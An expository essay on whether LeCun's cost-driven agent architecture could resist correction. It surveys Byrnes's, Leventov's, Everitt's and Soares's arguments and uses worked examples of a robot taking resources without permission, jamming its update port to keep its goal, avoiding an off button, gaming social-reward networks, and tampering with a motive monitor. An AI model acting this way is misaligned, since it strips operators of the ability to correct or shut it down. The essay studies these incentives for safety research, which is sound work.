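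Leventov's point about the world model matters because training the model can change what a fixed intrinsic cost measures. The cost takes latent states as its input, and Byrnes asked in the same discussion how it could stay fixed while training keeps changing those states. Suppose a term reads the motor's heat from the seventh number of the latent state, and further training moves this information to the twelfth. The same formula now measures something else. Freezing the encoder, as DINO-WM does, avoids the problem but prevents the agent from learning to represent new things. If the encoder keeps learning, engineers have to refit the intrinsic cost after each round of training, which is itself an external modification.

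### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes's first objection concerns the drives that LeCun suggests for the agent's upkeep and learning. Very different goals often call for the same means, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

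Byrnes applies the argument to three of LeCun's examples. An agent with a cost for low battery charge may predict that people will not always recharge it, and so look for a way to recharge without their permission. An agent with a cost for pain gains from controlling anyone who might damage it. An agent with a cost for boredom gains from being free to explore if people might not give it enough new things to do.

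Suppose a robot's planner assigns a penalty of 10 to an empty battery, and its world model predicts a 20 per cent chance that the staff will forget to charge the robot. Waiting for them then has an expected penalty of 2. Unplugging a lamp to use its socket has a penalty of 1 for lost time, so the planner unplugs the lamp, although nobody gave it a goal of independence. Adding a penalty of 3 for taking a socket without permission would raise that plan's total to 4, and the robot would wait. It would also wait if the chance of being forgotten fell to 5 per cent, because the expected penalty for waiting would then be 0.5.

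Resistance is therefore not inevitable, because drives like these favour it only when the planner predicts that some alternative will serve its objective better than relying on people. More capable agents can find more alternatives, and designers have to anticipate the ones that matter.

Byrnes argues that removing the three drives would not be enough. An agent may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give it reasons to keep working and gather resources. He considers the objection that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be good colleagues if others treat them well, and answers that most people also care about kindness, friendship and following norms. An agent without such motives might cooperate only while cooperation served its other goals.

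### Writing a cost for kindness

LeCun includes social terms in the intrinsic cost, so he could answer that his agent would have such motives. Byrnes's second objection is that nobody knows how to write them. LeCun's paper gives only a few phrases about them, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation:

1. A robot records video while it moves around at random.
2. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether someone is in pain.
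3. An engineer combines the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it, and trains a network to predict the score from a frame.
4. The engineer freezes the network and adds it to the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, while they deliriously thank it again and again. The network could give this scene the highest scores for company, interaction, joy and praise, and detect no pain. The scene matches every phrase in the specification, but the designers wanted nothing like it. Byrnes does not claim that the agent would necessarily do this, but he thinks some failure of this general kind is fairly likely.

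His third objection is that the agent would search for such failures. The frozen network has learned from ordinary scenes and may misjudge strange ones. The critic may also misjudge plans unlike anything the agent has done. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent edits films of happy people and discovers that the network gives certain textures extremely high scores. It then has a reason to keep the film running and to prevent people from switching it off. A search over plans would exploit the critic's errors just as CEM exploited the world model's.

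A penalty for unfamiliar situations might keep the search away from such errors. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. He also suggests that if people could read the critic well enough, they could compare the agent's aims directly with what they want, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

Commenters on Byrnes's post suggested ways to improve the social terms. One proposed training a network on realistic videos of people, then asking it how a typical person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes replied that a network trained to predict the next frame would need further training on labelled examples to answer such questions, which is the step he had already described. Another commenter proposed scoring each plan by how people today would judge its outcome if they were fully informed and nobody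 manipulated them, which would rule out the heroin example. Byrnes agreed that it is easy to find better social terms than LeCun's. But he said that an agent may understand what such people would think without having that as its goal, and that he knows of no proposal that gives strong grounds for confidence.

Byrnes does not think the problem is unsolvable. People are sometimes kind, so some mechanism in the brain must produce kindness, and he guesses that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode could describe the brain's counterpart of the intrinsic cost. He also sees an advantage in LeCun's kind of architecture, because researchers know where the world model and the critic are stored, what each one does and how training updates it, even if they can't interpret the numbers inside.

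Byrnes disagrees with LeCun most sharply about the order of the work. He would stop the rest of the research programme until someone had solved the problem of the social terms, rather than treat them as one detail among many in an early sketch. Otherwise, researchers might learn to build capable agents before they learn to make them care about people. LeCun expects gradual progress, which partly answers this concern because it would give engineers time to find faults in weaker systems. But Byrnes doubts that they could easily fix this kind of fault even if they could reproduce it in the laboratory.

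### A monitor for the agent's motives

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Leventov suggests a possible fix, which is to add an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's design. The controller would keep statistics on how much the social terms and the self-serving terms each contribute to the agent's choice of plan. The normal balance between them depends on the situation. For example, saving energy might usually decide how a robot moves its arm, while the happiness of the people around it might usually decide its plan for the day.

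The controller checks for departures from this pattern. Suppose social terms normally account for 70 per cent of the cost reduction that a day's plan achieves. If they account for only 10 per cent in a new plan, the controller either makes the agent think again at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor so that it proposes different plans.

This could catch a robot that starts to organise its day around its battery. But the controller relies on the social terms being accurate, so this does not answer Byrnes's second objection. The controller would classify a plan to keep people on heroin as unusually altruistic, because the plan would score very well on company, joy and praise.

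Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. A robot capable of that could also tamper with the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost, and he agrees with critics that this problem is unsolved. He points out that most other practical approaches to AI safety also lack a proof. He thinks conflict between social and selfish motives might be useful, because a completely obedient robot would be dangerous if bad people controlled it. That is a reason to limit who can correct an agent, but it does not help a legitimate operator whose correction the agent resists.

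He also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan meets human standards in fields such as ethics, psychology and physics. He notes that people disagree about those standards. One commenter could not see what code to write even if only one person's opinion mattered.

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that an agent could change what reaches the cost module without changing the module itself, for example by avoiding places where it would see the harm it had caused. People do this when they tell subordinates not to report bad news. The commenter concluded that making the module physically unchangeable would not be enough. An injury that the agent will never observe may add nothing to a plan's predicted cost, as with the misleading camera in the vault example.

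### Planning around a change of goal

An agent can have a reason to resist correction even if its cost function has no term for self-preservation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses agents that can foresee a change to their own reward function. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show which quantities affect which others and what an agent could gain by controlling them. The same argument applies to cost functions with the sign reversed.

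The designer first has to decide which cost function the agent should use to judge what happens after its cost function is changed. If it uses the new function, it gains from any change that makes low costs easier to achieve, and its best plan might be to install a function that always returns zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that judge the whole future by their current function. Such an agent gains nothing from installing an easier function, but it may prefer plans that keep its current one.

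Suppose a delivery robot's cost function counts the parcels still undelivered in the evening. At noon, its operator intends to switch it to cleaning floors. Without the switch, the robot would finish the day with 2 parcels undelivered. It could block the switch by jamming its update port, but the time this takes would leave 3. If it complies, it stops delivering at noon and leaves 6.

| World model | Predicted cost of complying | Predicted cost of blocking | Planner's choice |
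|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the switch | 6 | 3 | Block |
| Ignores the switch | 2 | 3 | Comply |

The first planner blocks the switch because its cost counts parcels but not clean floors. The second predicts that it will keep delivering all afternoon, so in its plans jamming the port only wastes time. It complies because of this mistaken prediction, which is off by 4 parcels. Everitt and colleagues draw the same distinction: agents that take account of a future change in their reward function may have an incentive to preserve the current one, while agents that plan as though it will stay the same do not.

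A penalty of 4 for blocking could also make the first planner comply, because the total for blocking would then be 7, against 6 for complying. But on a busy day when the switch would leave 20 parcels undelivered, the planner would jam the port despite the penalty. The operator's corrections would therefore be least secure when they conflicted most with the old goal.

### More than letting the operator press the button

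*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down, and does not manipulate or deceive them. The agent must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and keep the programmers able to correct it even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The planner that ignores the switch meets only part of this standard. It does not jam the port to protect its goal, but it would also not repair a broken port, because the repair would take time and bring no predicted benefit. If a shortcut through the server room saved one parcel but tore out the update cable, the planner would take it. Avoiding such damage requires a cost function with a term for keeping the port working and a world model that predicts what would break it.

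Soares and colleagues examine compensating the agent for a correction, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. In the delivery example, the switch raises the cost from 2 to 6, so the designer subtracts 4 whenever a switch occurs. Complying then costs 2 and blocking costs 3, so the planner complies even though it correctly predicts the switch. If the designer subtracted 6 instead, a day with a switch would cost 0 and a day without one would cost 2, so the robot would gain by provoking the operator into making the switch.

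Even exact compensation leaves the agent indifferent to whether the operator can still reach it, so it has no reason to maintain the port or to build the same compensation into another robot it programs. Soares and colleagues conclude that none of the proposals they examine has been shown to meet all their requirements. LeCun could add such a compensation to his cost module, but somebody would have to recalculate it as the predicted effect of a correction changed, which again conflicts with an immutable cost.

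### Whether the planner would go on ignoring the change

Ignoring future corrections makes a planner less competent. The delivery robot might set out for the far side of town at five to twelve and still have a van full of parcels when it receives its new goal. A repair robot might dismantle a lift, then receive a goal that gives it no reason to reassemble it. An agent that expected the switch and cared about the handover would finish a short job and leave things in order. If a planner ignores the switch, its operators have to arrange an orderly handover themselves, perhaps by making changes only between jobs.

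Planners such as DINO-WM already ignore some possible changes of goal when planning, because of how they search. CEM and gradient-based planning choose every action in a plan under the current cost, and the rollout assumes that the agent will execute them all. The world model predicts the results of delivering and of cleaning, but not which the agent will do after noon, because the planner supplies the actions. When the operator changes the cost, the next search uses the new one, and the old search did not penalize the change.

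An off switch is different because the world model can learn its effect. Suppose the training recordings contain moments when someone pressed a red button and the robot stopped responding to commands. An accurate world model will learn that actions have no effect after the button is pressed. In a rollout that includes a press, the parcels stay where they are, so the predicted cost is high. The planner can then select a plan that keeps people away from the button, even though the search assumes a fixed cost.

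Changes of goal could affect planning through other parts of LeCun's design. If the short-term memory held many cases where parcels went undelivered after an operator sat down at the terminal, each scored by the old cost, the critic would learn to predict a high cost for that scene. The planner might then avoid the operator without predicting the change of goal. A high-level world model that predicts whole afternoons instead of single movements could also learn that a visit from the operator usually ends the deliveries.

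A capable model would probably learn about interventions unless engineers tried to prevent it, because training rewards accurate prediction and interventions are regular events with visible consequences. Engineers could delete interventions from the training recordings, but the model might still infer them from calendars, conversations or the behaviour of other robots. Deleting them would also make the model worse at predicting people.

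Engineers could instead let the model learn about interventions but stop the planner from using that knowledge. They might give the world model an extra input that records whether an operator has intervened, then always set it to "no" during planning. The planner would then compare actions as if its commands would continue to work. This is closer to the design that Everitt and colleagues analyse, because it does not depend on keeping information about interventions out of the model. The extra input must still cover every kind of intervention, including someone unplugging the machine. The critic's estimates must also assume no intervention, or they will bring its effects back into the plan.

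### What experiments have covered

Byrnes's claim that a search finds errors in learned components is the best-tested part of this dispute. Tian and colleagues repeatedly saw sampling planners find such errors, but the errors concerned movements in small simulated tasks. Their experiments did not involve a network that scores human happiness or a critic that predicts intrinsic cost.

Tests in which a robot arm accepts a new goal image provide little evidence about whether a planner would resist correction, because the arm's planner had no way to block the change. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were built on language models, so their behaviour is also weak evidence, for either side, about a planner with an explicit cost function. Byrnes's account of hunger and curiosity, Leventov's controller and LeCun's assurance that engineers can contain the risks all rest on argument. The conclusions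 of the formal analyses by Everitt and colleagues and by Soares and colleagues hold for a real agent only if it plans in the way they assume.

Researchers could test the incentive to preserve a goal without building anything dangerous. They could train a world model on a simulated delivery robot that has a lever for disabling its operator's controls. The operator would sometimes change the robot's job or switch it off. If the argument is right, the planner should start pulling the lever once its rollouts extend past the intervention and predict a greater loss from the intervention than from pulling the lever. It should do so sooner for the off switch than for a change of job, and a critic trained on earlier interventions should narrow the difference. Fixing the extra input at "no" should stop the behaviour in both cases. If the planner left the lever alone even when its predictions favoured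 pulling it, the argument would be missing something about how these planners search.
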